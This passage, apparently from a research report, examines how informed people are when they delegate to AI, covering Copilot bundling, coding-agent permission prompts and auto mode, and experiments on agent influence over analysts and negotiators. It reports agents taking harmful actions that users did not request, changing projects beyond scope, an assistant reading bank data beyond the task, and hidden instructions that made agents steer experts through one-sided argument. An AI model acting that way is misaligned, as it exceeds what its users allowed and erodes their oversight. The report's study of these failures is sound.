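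Neither Microsoft nor the ACCC has published that number. At the time of the offer, iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* reported that even the number of eligible people was unknown. The ACCC believes that "many" subscribers would have chosen Classic had they known about it, though in its court filing it says only that many "may" have done so.

Even a published count of refunds would not show the catch rate and the reversal rate separately. Suppose that 1,000 people who had never heard of Classic got the email, 500 read and understood it, and 100 of those switched. The catch rate is 50% and the reversal rate is 20%, but the count shows only that 10% of recipients switched. It would be the same if all 1,000 had understood the offer and 900 had turned it down. Microsoft could learn from the count what the email achieved, but nobody could learn from it whether a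 better email would have achieved more.

A Microsoft spokesperson admitted to Windows Central that some eligible subscribers had received a wrong link (*Microsoft apologizes to 2.7 million misled users*). Users had complained that they could switch only to the Personal version of Classic, which was no use to a family. Anyone who gave up at that point, or who mistook the unexpected refund email for a scam, would count as having kept Copilot.

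The larger difficulty is that the email combined a choice about AI with a choice about money. A subscriber on the annual Personal plan who had renewed once could get $50 back, and save $50 a year after that, by switching to Classic. She might like Copilot and still prefer the money. Another subscriber might dislike Copilot but keep it because Microsoft warned that Classic might not get new features, or because staying took no effort. In its filing, the ACCC acknowledges that people might have switched to save money, because they did not want AI, or for both reasons.

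Measuring how many people object to the AI itself would require offering both plans at the same price. Something close to this happened in the United Kingdom. According to the CMA, from January 2025 Microsoft gave existing customers Copilot at no extra cost until their current subscription ran out, and only then moved them to a more expensive plan. Maddocks mentions that users could switch Copilot off from the same month. Customers who did so during the free period saved no money, so they must have had some other reason. Counting them would still understate how many customers didn't want Copilot, because it is easier to ignore a button than to find the setting that removes it.

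### Having, using and delegating

The subscribers described so far have had access to Copilot but may not have used it. If the woman with the Personal plan never clicks its icon, she has paid $50 for something she didn't want. That is a fair reason for a consumer regulator to step in, but no AI system has decided anything for her.

She may also *use* Copilot. She might ask for three ways to open a letter to her landlord, take half of one and write the rest herself. Copilot has helped with the wording, but she has decided what to write. If she instead tells Copilot to answer the landlord and sends the reply without reading it, she has *delegated*, and Copilot determines what she concedes and asks for. People read drafts with varying degrees of care, so there is no sharp line between using and delegating. There is one between having Copilot and using it, because using it takes a click.

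These distinctions greatly affect the uninformed share. Suppose 1,000 subscribers all have Copilot, and 600 of them don't know they could have done without it. If having Copilot counts as delegating, the uninformed share is 60%. Now suppose only 100 of the 1,000 ever let Copilot decide something for them, and 20 of those misunderstand what it does. Counting one delegation per person, the uninformed share of actual delegations is 20%.

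Counting everyone who has a feature tends to inflate the uninformed share, because the people who know least about a feature they didn't request are often those who never use it and so delegate nothing to it. Someone who asks Copilot to write to her landlord at least knows that it exists and writes letters. The two percentages also measure different mistakes, since the 600 are wrong about which plans were on sale and the 20 are wrong about what the assistant does. A subscriber could know about the Classic plan and still not know that Copilot might promise her landlord an extra month's rent.

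Having a feature can still matter, because a person with an assistant one click away will probably try it sooner than a person who has to sign up for one. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft hid the Classic plans partly to increase the uptake of Copilot. Lawyers at another Australian firm, Morrissey, Mellifont and Kyung, see the bundling as part of a wider industry effort to make money from AI through existing subscriptions. If they are right, many more people will soon have AI features they did not ask for, and some of them will go on to delegate. But getting a feature by default does not determine whether a later decision to delegate is informed. Someone who got Copilot by default and learned to use it over a year may understand it better than someone who chose it on the day it came out.

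The gap between having an AI feature and delegating to it also depends on whether the feature acts only when asked. Copilot writes a letter when someone asks for one, so a person can have it without delegating to it. If an email program came with an AI filter that was on by default and moved messages out of the inbox, everyone who had the filter would be delegating from the first day, and those who never noticed it would be completely unaware that they were.

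### Summaries above search results

AI summaries in web search fall somewhere between the letter-writer and the filter. When a person types a query, the search engine puts a few AI-written paragraphs above the usual list of links. She asked it to find something, but she didn't ask for a summary. Software was ranking the links long before it wrote summaries, so AI took over that decision from another program, not from her. But she used to choose which pages to open, compare them and make up her mind herself, and the summary can take over that work.

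Whether a search engine's AI summary settles a question depends on the person reading it. Suppose a woman wants to know if she can take a certain painkiller with her blood-pressure tablets. She may scroll past the summary to a page from the health service, read the summary and then open that page to check, or take them together because the summary called it safe. A count of how often summaries appear would include all three cases, although she lets the AI settle the question only in the last.

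Whether users click links is only slightly better evidence of delegation than whether an AI summary appears in their search results. Someone who asks about a medication and opens no links may have relied on the summary, or may have phoned a pharmacist. For a query about the capital of Mongolia, the absence of a click means very little, because the user had hardly anything to decide.

Comparing searches that produce a summary with searches that don't can also mislead, because search engines don't choose at random which queries get one. A short factual question might be both more likely to get a summary and less likely to need a click, in which case people would click less on those searches even if the summaries had no effect. Removing summaries at random for some users would solve this problem, because the two groups would then be asking the same kinds of questions. Such an experiment can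 show how much the summaries change what people do, but not whether people want them.

Measuring a reversal rate requires giving users a real choice, such as a prompt to keep or hide AI summaries, and counting the share who hide them. A switch deep in a settings menu is a poor substitute because many people may not know it exists, as with the Classic plan.

### People who say they don't use AI

Surveys can make uninformed delegation look almost universal. A pollster asks people whether they use AI, then whether they have recently used products such as navigation apps, streaming services and shopping sites, all of which contain some AI. People who answer "no" and then "yes" appear to be using AI without knowing it.

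Many of the people the survey counts as unaware lack only the knowledge that a feature counts as AI. A man who follows his navigation app through an unfamiliar town knows that the app is choosing the route, wants it to, and can ignore it whenever he likes. He knows everything relevant to his choice, and learning that the app's method counts as AI would probably not change what he does. The survey also counts as unaware a woman who believes that a shop's website shows her the best-selling kettles first. It actually shows the ones that software predicts she will pay most for, and knowing that might well change what she does.

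The result also depends on which products the pollster lists. If the list includes enough everyday products, nearly everyone will count as an AI user, and the gap between reported and actual use will widen even though no one has delegated anything more. A useful survey would instead ask what people think each product decides for them, and whether they would keep using it if they learned they were wrong about that.

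The same surveys miss people who know they use AI but misjudge what it will do. The man who thought his assistant would only list phone contracts is now tied to a two-year contract he never meant to sign. He would say that he uses AI, and he would also tick the assistant on the list. Because his two answers match, the pollster would count him as aware.

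## How users of coding agents approve actions or stop being asked

Some AI agents ask before they act, and the companies that make them can count users' responses. The best records come from coding agents, which are AI systems that write software and, in doing so, change files, install components and run commands on the user's computer. Anthropic, the US company that makes Claude Code, has published several analyses of how people supervise it. Independent researchers have surveyed people who use Claude Code and similar products.

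Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a hotel's booking page shows the wrong dates. The agent reads the relevant files, then asks her to approve a command that would run the site's tests. She can refuse, approve it once, or give standing permission for commands of that kind so that the agent doesn't ask about them again. She can also write standing permissions into a settings file or turn off approval requests altogether.

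According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in Manual mode asks for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Manual was the default mode until August 2026. Each permission prompt is a voluntariness check, but a developer may answer prompts all day, whereas Microsoft's subscribers got one email about the Classic plan.

### What approval rates show

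In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code can also present a plan for approval, and users reject 39% of those plans. Anthropic thinks the contrast suggests that many people approve commands by reflex. It says users have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to the prompts, often in the middle of a project.

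The approval rate alone can't show whether approvals are informed, because most requests are harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of them for things the user wouldn't want. A user who studies every request and refuses those 30 approves 97%. So does a user who looks only at the first word of each command, refuses 30 harmless ones because she doesn't recognise that word, and approves all the bad ones.

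The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have become better at proposing actions they want. Some users who refused most often may also have changed their settings so that they no longer see the prompts.

The comparison with plans is more informative because it shows that these users do reject some things. But a plan gives them more to object to, and rejecting it may be the easiest way to ask for a revision. People also care more about what the agent builds than about which commands it uses. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimated that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A developer may scrutinise the plan because she intends to leave the commands to the agent.

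### A dangerous command among harmless ones

Anthropic tested whether people read permission prompts by inserting one that an attentive reader would refuse. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

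Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command and 910 approved it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

In the formula, the prompt is the check. If there had been no prompt, the agent could have run the command without any tester knowing, so all 1,053 delegations would have been uninformed. The 13.6% is therefore the catch rate multiplied by the reversal rate. If nearly everyone who recognised the danger refused, the catch rate was about 14%.

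The measured miss rate may have been higher than it would be in ordinary work, because the testers were not working on their own code. Some may have recognised the danger and approved the command anyway, since it couldn't damage anything of theirs and they wanted to finish the job. They would count as having missed it although they were informed. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may read more carefully than they usually do at work. The test can't show which effect was larger.

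The 17% and 5% figures come from different people, since each tester saw only one planted command. Anthropic does not explain how it decided when the command would appear. If the timing was random, fatigue is the most likely explanation for the fall. Otherwise, the testers who had got through 50 prompts may have included more people who approve quickly.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the test in its announcement that an automated check would replace these prompts by default, and the worse people did on the test, the stronger its case for the change. This doesn't imply that the counts are wrong, but it makes evidence from people with nothing to gain worth looking for.

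Anthropic also studied real work, where users, unlike the testers, had something to lose. It had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among the flagged sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, that the user had not explicitly asked for. But flagged sessions are far from typical, and a user may have allowed the action through an earlier standing rule rather than by approving a prompt unread.

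### What developers say about their own attention

Two independent surveys from late 2026 also found a good deal of inattention, though less than the planted command would suggest. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

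People tend to overrate their own diligence, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower than 48%. Even someone who reads carefully on most days may miss the one command that matters. Three quarters of the respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If that is true of the testers too, the planted command should have stood out. Yet few of them refused it, which suggests either that people overstate their extra care or that the testers did not much mind what happened in a test environment.

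One interview participant said he had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so similar that he "stopped caring". Another said he had three hours to deliver something and decided not to read anything. He could have read the requests, but that would have risked his deadline, so a clearer prompt might not have helped him much.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. The share who said they often did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for reaching the internet or connected tools. But 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review, so inattention looks about two or three times as common when measured across all seven types as it does for any one type.

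Developers who carefully checked the code an agent wrote were hardly more careful about its actions. Of those who reviewed most or all of the code closely, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code doesn't reveal everything the agent did. The hotel's developer can read the repaired booking page line by line and be fully informed about the code she accepts, but that code may not show whether the agent deleted a backup or read a password file while making the repair.

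Wu and colleagues found that developers who had heard about the dangers of agents approved actions less carefully than those who had not. Almost three quarters of the developers knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Of these, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers took account of how often and how long people had used agents.

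Knowing about incidents presumably doesn't make people careless. Some other trait, such as enthusiasm for the technology, may lead people both to read about agents and to trust them. Most of these developers already know that agents can be dangerous, but they don't know what particular command they are being asked to approve unless they read the prompt.

Both surveys relied on volunteers, so their percentages may not hold for developers in general. They also relied on people's accounts of their own behavior. But neither research group was selling an alternative to permission prompts, and both found that many people approve actions they haven't examined.

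### Choosing not to be asked

A person who never reads the prompts may have decided that she doesn't want them. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that the agent loses its speed advantage if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Turning the prompts off gives such a person the setting she wants.

The best evidence of deliberate choice is how people's habits change with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed how people used Claude Code when it still asked about each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Someone had to change a setting to get full automatic approval, so people must have considered the matter for at least some of these sessions.

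More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work that follows one instruction. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but other explanations fit the same figures. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. The averages also don't show that the people who turned off the prompts were the ones who interrupted. The study covered only people who had signed up since late September, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start, so the trend doesn't necessarily show that individuals became more trusting.

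Many interruptions have little to do with risk. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or correct the agent, and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Wu and colleagues similarly found that 65% of developers step in because the agent has misunderstood the task, but only 34% because it is about to run a risky or destructive command. A developer who interrupts is following the work, although she may know little about the individual commands. Even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without stepping in, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

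By August 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts bypassed, according to Anthropic. The command-line option for this has the word "dangerously" in its name, so anyone who types it has seen a warning of sorts. Some users have good reason to ignore it. An agent running on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it can do little damage, and 82% of respondents to the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled environment. The share of users who bypass prompts may differ from 25%, because heavy users account for more sessions. Some users may also have set bypassing as their default months ago and forgotten about it.

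Users can deliberately grant narrower standing permissions because of a mistaken belief. As of June 2026, about half of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule letting it run some commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and 43% had rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, but it isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule.

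The second kind of rule permits nearly anything in practice, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A developer who knows this and accepts it is informed. But the rule sounds limited, and a developer who thinks she has allowed only the small scripts she saw the agent run that morning has misunderstood it. Anthropic says that many users set up such rules for convenience, which could be true of either developer.

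Many developers want something between constant questions and none. *Hedwig* (2026), a proposal for adjusting how much freedom coding agents have, surveyed 21 experienced users. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected came up. The sample is small, but these users had clearly thought about how often they wanted to be asked. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22% of respondents refuse to give blanket permission and want the agent to ask each time.

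People who want an AI agent to ask before it acts may still not consider the question when it does. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with 113 people who supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, appointments and an airport trip. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the day's goals required, such as reading the user's bank activity to help with the trip budget. Some participants could set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

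Salerno and colleagues report that those participants mostly chose "ask". The participants' rules blocked less of the overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to an AI model, and people explicitly approved most of the overreach when the assistant asked. They may have thought that looking at bank activity was a sensible way to plan a budget, in which case they approved it knowingly. But if they wanted to keep the assistant to its assigned tasks, choosing "ask" did not achieve that.

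### One session, several uninformed shares

A single session can include both an informed standing permission and many actions that nobody reads. In the sessions Anthropic analysed, people typically gave about four instructions, and each led to around ten actions. Suppose the hotel's developer has a session with 40 actions. Beforehand, she had read what the settings do and let the agent edit files and run tests in the booking site's folder without asking. That permission covers 30 of the actions. The agent asks about the other ten, and she reads two of the requests and approves eight without reading them.

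| What is counted | Total | Uninformed | Uninformed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing permissions | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Answers to permission prompts | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Actions, if an informed standing permission covers the ones she never saw | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| Actions, if she has to know about each one | 40 | 38 | 95% |

The last row sets too high a standard for most purposes. Hiring a plumber can be an informed choice even if the customer doesn't know every tool he will use. Similarly, when the developer chose not to be asked about edits and tests, she delegated those decisions, so she agreed to the 30 actions.

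But the developer's informed permission covers only what she had in mind. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and the agent changed others too. If the developer had forgotten that her folder also held another hotel's site, her standing permission would rest on a mistake. The first row of the table would then go from 0% to 100%, and the share of actions in the third row could rise a great deal.

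The 80% in the second row may also overstate the problem, since so little is at stake in a request to list some files that approving it unread may be voluntary enough. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. Most unread approvals in a session like this one therefore probably don't matter, but the planted-command test found a low refusal rate for the few actions that do.

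When one developer approves every prompt without reading it and another knowingly turns the prompts off, the agent does much the same work for both, and neither knows which commands it ran. A count of answers to prompts would record dozens of inattentive approvals for the first developer and none for the second. If the first developer also turned the prompts off, her inattentive approvals would disappear from the data, but she would know no more about what the agent does.

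### The new default

In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default approval setting in Claude Code, which applies to users who don't choose one. In March, it had launched auto mode, in which an automated check approves actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* then described the existing default, which asked users to approve every file change and command, as "purposefully conservative". Auto mode was at first available only on Team plans, and an administrator had to approve its use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). Anyone who used auto mode before August had therefore chosen it, or their administrator had.

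*PSA* (Hall, 2026) reported on 14 August that auto mode had become the default that day for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. People who had never set a starting mode received a notice in the product, and their new sessions began without the earlier approval questions. Those who had set a different default might see a one-time prompt asking whether they wanted to switch. Nothing changed for people who had pinned a default or whose administrator had set one. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on these plans the following week, which extended the change beyond Claude Code, whose users are mostly programmers.

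The developer with the hotel site could now delegate all 40 actions in her session without having decided to be asked less. She is informed if she read the notice and liked the idea, but if she dismissed it to get back to work, she gave standing permission by default, without considering it. Before August, a session with full automatic approval was at least some evidence that someone had chosen it. A session in auto mode is now much weaker evidence of a choice, because people who do nothing also end up in auto mode.

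Anthropic warned in February that the old default, which asked users to approve actions, pushed new users toward supervising that way. Part of the rise in automatic approval might therefore reflect users eventually changing a setting they had never wanted.

The effect of switching to auto mode depends on how the user handled prompts before. Someone who considered each command hands over real decisions, while someone who clicked through every prompt gives up only a formality. Someone who had bypassed all prompts and accepts the one-time offer of auto mode gets more checking than before, though a machine does it.

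The number of people who switched back would help tell them apart. It would be a better measure than Microsoft's refunds, because users can change modes with a keyboard shortcut and get no money back for doing so. Anthropic has published neither that number nor the share of users who accepted the one-time prompt.

Anthropic could learn more by comparing people who joined just before 14 August with people who joined just after, since the two groups probably want similar things. In the February study, when people had to turn on full automatic approval, about 20% of new users' sessions ran with it. If, for example, 90% of new users' sessions now ran without the old questions, the default would account for up to 70 percentage points. Not all of those sessions would be uninformed, because some people who thought it reckless to bypass every check may be happy to let an automated check decide. To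 distinguish them from people who never noticed the default, Anthropic would have to ask a random sample of new users to choose a mode before their first session.

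## Analysts and sellers who did not see what their agent changed

A user who sees a permission prompt knows there is a decision to make. But an agent can also influence the result without a prompt, by recommending a method or settling on a price. Anthropic measured this kind of influence in two experiments. In the first, analysts used an agent for a statistical study, and in the second, Anthropic employees let agents buy and sell their belongings. All the participants knew that an AI agent was working for them, but Anthropic did not tell them one important fact about it.

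### Four choices and a hidden coin flip

People usually assume that when experts use AI agents, the agent does the computing and the expert still makes the important decisions. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic summarised in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, published on 27 October 2026. They studied people experienced in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with what causes what. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, they recruited 61 people, of whom 50 used Claude Code and 11 chose to work without an agent.

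The participants had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend whether to roll it out or discontinue it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the four choices of method this required, each between two defensible options.

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
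| How to compare farms | Compare their results, adjusting for other differences | Compare how much their results changed over time |
| Which farms to assess | All the cooperative's members | Only the farms enrolled in the programme |
| How to weight them | By how much each farm produces | Every farm equally |

For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the participant's agent would favour. The agent received its assigned option in hidden instructions. It had to argue honestly, leave the data unaltered and back down if the data clearly contradicted its position.

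One analyst's agent might recommend yield per hectare because it directly measures what the land produces. If the coin had landed the other way, the agent might have pointed out that a bigger harvest doesn't help a farmer who spent more than the extra crop was worth. Both arguments are reasonable, and an analyst who heard only one could easily accept it.

Analysts chose the side the agent argued for 86% of the time. A coin flip decided that side, so they would have chosen it about half the time if the agent had had no influence. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent argued for it than when it argued for the alternative. Assuming that hardly anyone opposed the agent out of contrariness, about 72 of every 100 choices would have been different if the coin had landed the other way. In half of those 72, the agent happened to argue for the method the analyst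 would have chosen without it. The agent changed the other 36 choices.

When analysts stated a view before the agent did, they changed their choice in 60% of cases if the agent disagreed and in 6% if it agreed. This comparison probably rests on few cases. The agent spoke first in 77% of the 200 choices, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), so the analyst spoke first in at most about 46. In 39% of choices, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The researchers suspect that many analysts had no opinion yet when the agent offered one.

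### Why the final recommendation moved less

A fifth coin flip decided which recommendation the agent would favour. When the agent favoured rolling out the programme, 54% of analysts recommended a rollout, compared with 36% when the agent favoured discontinuing it. This 18-point gap is much smaller than the 72-point gap for the choices of method, and it could be due to chance.

The main analysis adjusted for some of the participants' characteristics and accounted for a third possible answer, prolonging the programme. It estimated the effect at 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069. If the agent's side made no difference, an effect at least this large in the expected direction would still turn up about 7% of the time, and researchers usually want less than 5%. Without the adjustment the p-value is 0.037, which is below that threshold, as TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out. Both p-values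 come from one-sided tests, which count only effects in the expected direction, and a two-sided test would roughly double them.

The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration hardly matters for an effect of 72 points, but it matters more for a borderline result, where a small change in the analysis can decide whether it counts as significant.

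The researchers attribute the weaker effect to the recommendation's close link to the analyst's own numbers. The programme had to reach a set level of effectiveness, so an analyst whose estimate fell short had good reason to recommend ending it, whatever the agent said. The agent may still have persuaded some analysts to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. The measured effect on such recommendations was 23 points, but even less certain (p = 0.110).

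But the agent had already influenced the estimate. A programme might pass the threshold when the analyst measures yield per hectare and fail when he measures yield per unit of cost. Herdağdelen and colleagues tried to predict each analyst's recommendation from the sides the agent had taken on the four choices of method. Among analysts who did not give the third answer, the predictions were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory and covers at most 50 people, so the 82% is imprecise, but it suggests that an agent can influence a recommendation a good deal without arguing for it.

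### What the analysts said about their choices

After the task, participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, so they hadn't just clicked through the work. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

Press reports often present the 15% as the share who credited the agent with their reasoning, as UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* does in relaying an Al Jazeera report. The paper counts any mention of the agent, so the share who credited it with an argument may be lower. But people may leave out the agent without meaning to hide anything. Someone asked why he measured yield per hectare will naturally give the reason for doing so, and he probably wouldn't name the textbook if he had learned it from one.

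Of those who answered the final questionnaire, 52% considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* combines this with the 86% in its headline to report that analysts made the decision the agent pushed them toward and considered it their own. But the 86% refers to choices of method, while the ownership question was about the recommendation, which the agent directly influenced much less. An analyst who worked out his recommendation from his estimate had some reason to call it his own, though he may not have realised how much the estimate depended on the agent.

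Participants who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as the others, and nobody guessed that researchers had made the agent favor one side. TecnoAndroid describes a separate series of experiments in which Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro gave 3,132 people hard questions along with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. People could decline to answer. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence in their answers nearly doubled.

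Experts may be especially bad at noticing such influence. The Transmitter describes a study in which researchers showed students and experienced estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed both groups equally. The students admitted this, but most of the estate agents denied it and said they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgment. Surveys that ask professionals how much they rely on AI may therefore underestimate its influence, as Turner also concludes from the analysts' answers.

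### Strengthened preferences and good arguments

Herdağdelen and colleagues deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences, so the 86% probably overstates how often people follow an agent that hasn't been told to favor one option. An ordinary agent might present both options, or mention its preference only once.

But an ordinary agent isn't neutral. When the researchers didn't assign the agent a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, KIberblick reports. The coin flips in the experiment pushed about equal numbers of analysts each way, but an agent with a settled preference would push nearly all of its users the same way. If a hundred analysts followed it, their studies would tend to agree, and a reader might mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

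In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), however, AI analysts given the same data and hypothesis produced estimates that ranged from negative to positive on one task. Their conclusions varied with the underlying model and with the persona their instructions assigned, from sceptical to eager to confirm the hypothesis. A user who picks a model, or works with instructions that a colleague wrote, may make some conclusions more likely without knowing it.

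TecnoAndroid also objects that someone who follows a convincing and methodologically sound argument has not given up his intellectual autonomy. This is true, so the 86% does not measure blind obedience. An analyst who hears the case for yield per hectare, checks it against what he knows and agrees has used his judgment. But in most of the choices, he would also have agreed with the opposite case if the agent had made it. He may not have considered why the alternative is just as reasonable as the method he accepted.

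The researchers attribute the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option". The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. The researchers leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along. Participants who took no position and asked no questions about a choice seem more likely to have gone along with it, though a practitioner can weigh two familiar methods silently.

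A human colleague who spoke first and argued well might have had just as much influence. KIberblick compares the result to anchoring, the tendency of people to shift their judgment toward the first figure or proposal they hear. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974. The experiment did not include a human adviser, so it can't show that people defer more to AI than to each other. But with a human colleague, an analyst usually knows something about that person's preferences and can ask another colleague who disagrees.

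The study also covered only one task and used synthetic data. The participants knew the statistics but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. An economist who had studied farms for twenty years might have had firmer views about how to measure them.

Like the drivers who think their car will brake for anything, these analysts meant to hand over part of a job and handed over more than they realised. How many of them count as uninformed depends on what they had to know. All 50 knew they were using an agent, but that standard is too low, because they could know that and still misjudge who was making the decisions. None knew that the agent's preferences had come from a coin flip, but requiring them to know this would be too strict, because people who ask for advice rarely know where the adviser's preferences come from.

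A more useful standard is whether the analyst recognised a choice of method as a choice and considered both options. Nobody measured this directly. The closest figure is 39%, the share of choices in which the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. That may be too high, because some analysts will have considered the options without saying so, or too low, because those who took a position may have considered only the option the agent recommended.

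### A market run by agents

The analysts could at least question and overrule their agent as they worked. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), people handed over whole negotiations and could not step in once trading began. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office volunteered to let Claude trade for them. Claude interviewed each for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each had a $100 budget. For a week, the agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals in the office's messaging system without consulting the people they represented.

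Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants could watch one market of each kind in the messaging system, but they did not know that the markets used different mixes of models or which market was real. They learned after completing a survey that the real market, whose deals they would carry out, was one of the all-Opus markets. So nobody lost money because of a weaker agent, and the losses described below are what people would have lost if a mixed market had been real.

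The real market produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. One participant bought a snowboard identical to one he already owned, but people were mostly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

In the mixed markets, the stronger model, Opus, did better on most measures. A Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, while an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. A lab-grown ruby sold for $35 with Haiku and $65 with Opus, partly because Haiku opened at $40 and the buyer bargained it down, while Opus opened at $60 and several buyers bid the price up.

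These are extreme examples. Across 161 items that sold at least twice in the four markets, using Opus raised the price by an average of $2.68 when it was the seller's agent and lowered it by $2.45 when it was the buyer's. Those differences are roughly 13% and 12% of the average price, which was about $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. The price estimates cover only completed sales, and Anthropic notes that they may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

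Participants who told their agents to negotiate aggressively gained little from it. They didn't pay less for what they bought, and although their own items sold for about $6 more, almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. Someone who told Claude to lowball every seller might well have thought the instruction determined her prices, when the model made more difference. Instructions may matter more in other settings, since other researchers have found that they affect how well agents negotiate.

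### What the participants noticed

After the trading, participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as the midpoint. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

The ratings are weaker evidence for this than they seem. On such a scale, a deal unfair to the buyer and one unfair to the seller average out to 4. A person can also correctly think a price is fair while missing a better one. For example, the owner of a broken bike might be right that $38 is reasonable without knowing that a better agent could have got $65.

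Participants also ranked the four versions by what they had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. This split could easily be due to chance. But at least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the test could have missed a moderate preference. People may also have ranked a version highly because they got something they liked, even if they paid a few dollars more.

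These participants had more information than ordinary customers, because Anthropic showed them the results of all four versions before they ranked them. The owner of the bike could compare her results, although she didn't know that different models had represented her. In an ordinary market she would sell the bike once, for $38, and wouldn't regret using the weaker agent because she would never find out about the $65.

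The participants were volunteers from an AI company and were presumably more willing than most people to let an AI trade for them. They also knew a lot about AI models, so people outside the industry would probably be even less likely to suspect that a difference in price came from the model.

### What a question at the start could have revealed

If Anthropic had asked the sellers at the start whether they understood that Claude would trade for them without checking back, they could truthfully have said yes. The analysts could also have truthfully said that they understood they were using an agent and wanted to. These answers would have shown that both groups delegated willingly, but not what they didn't know.

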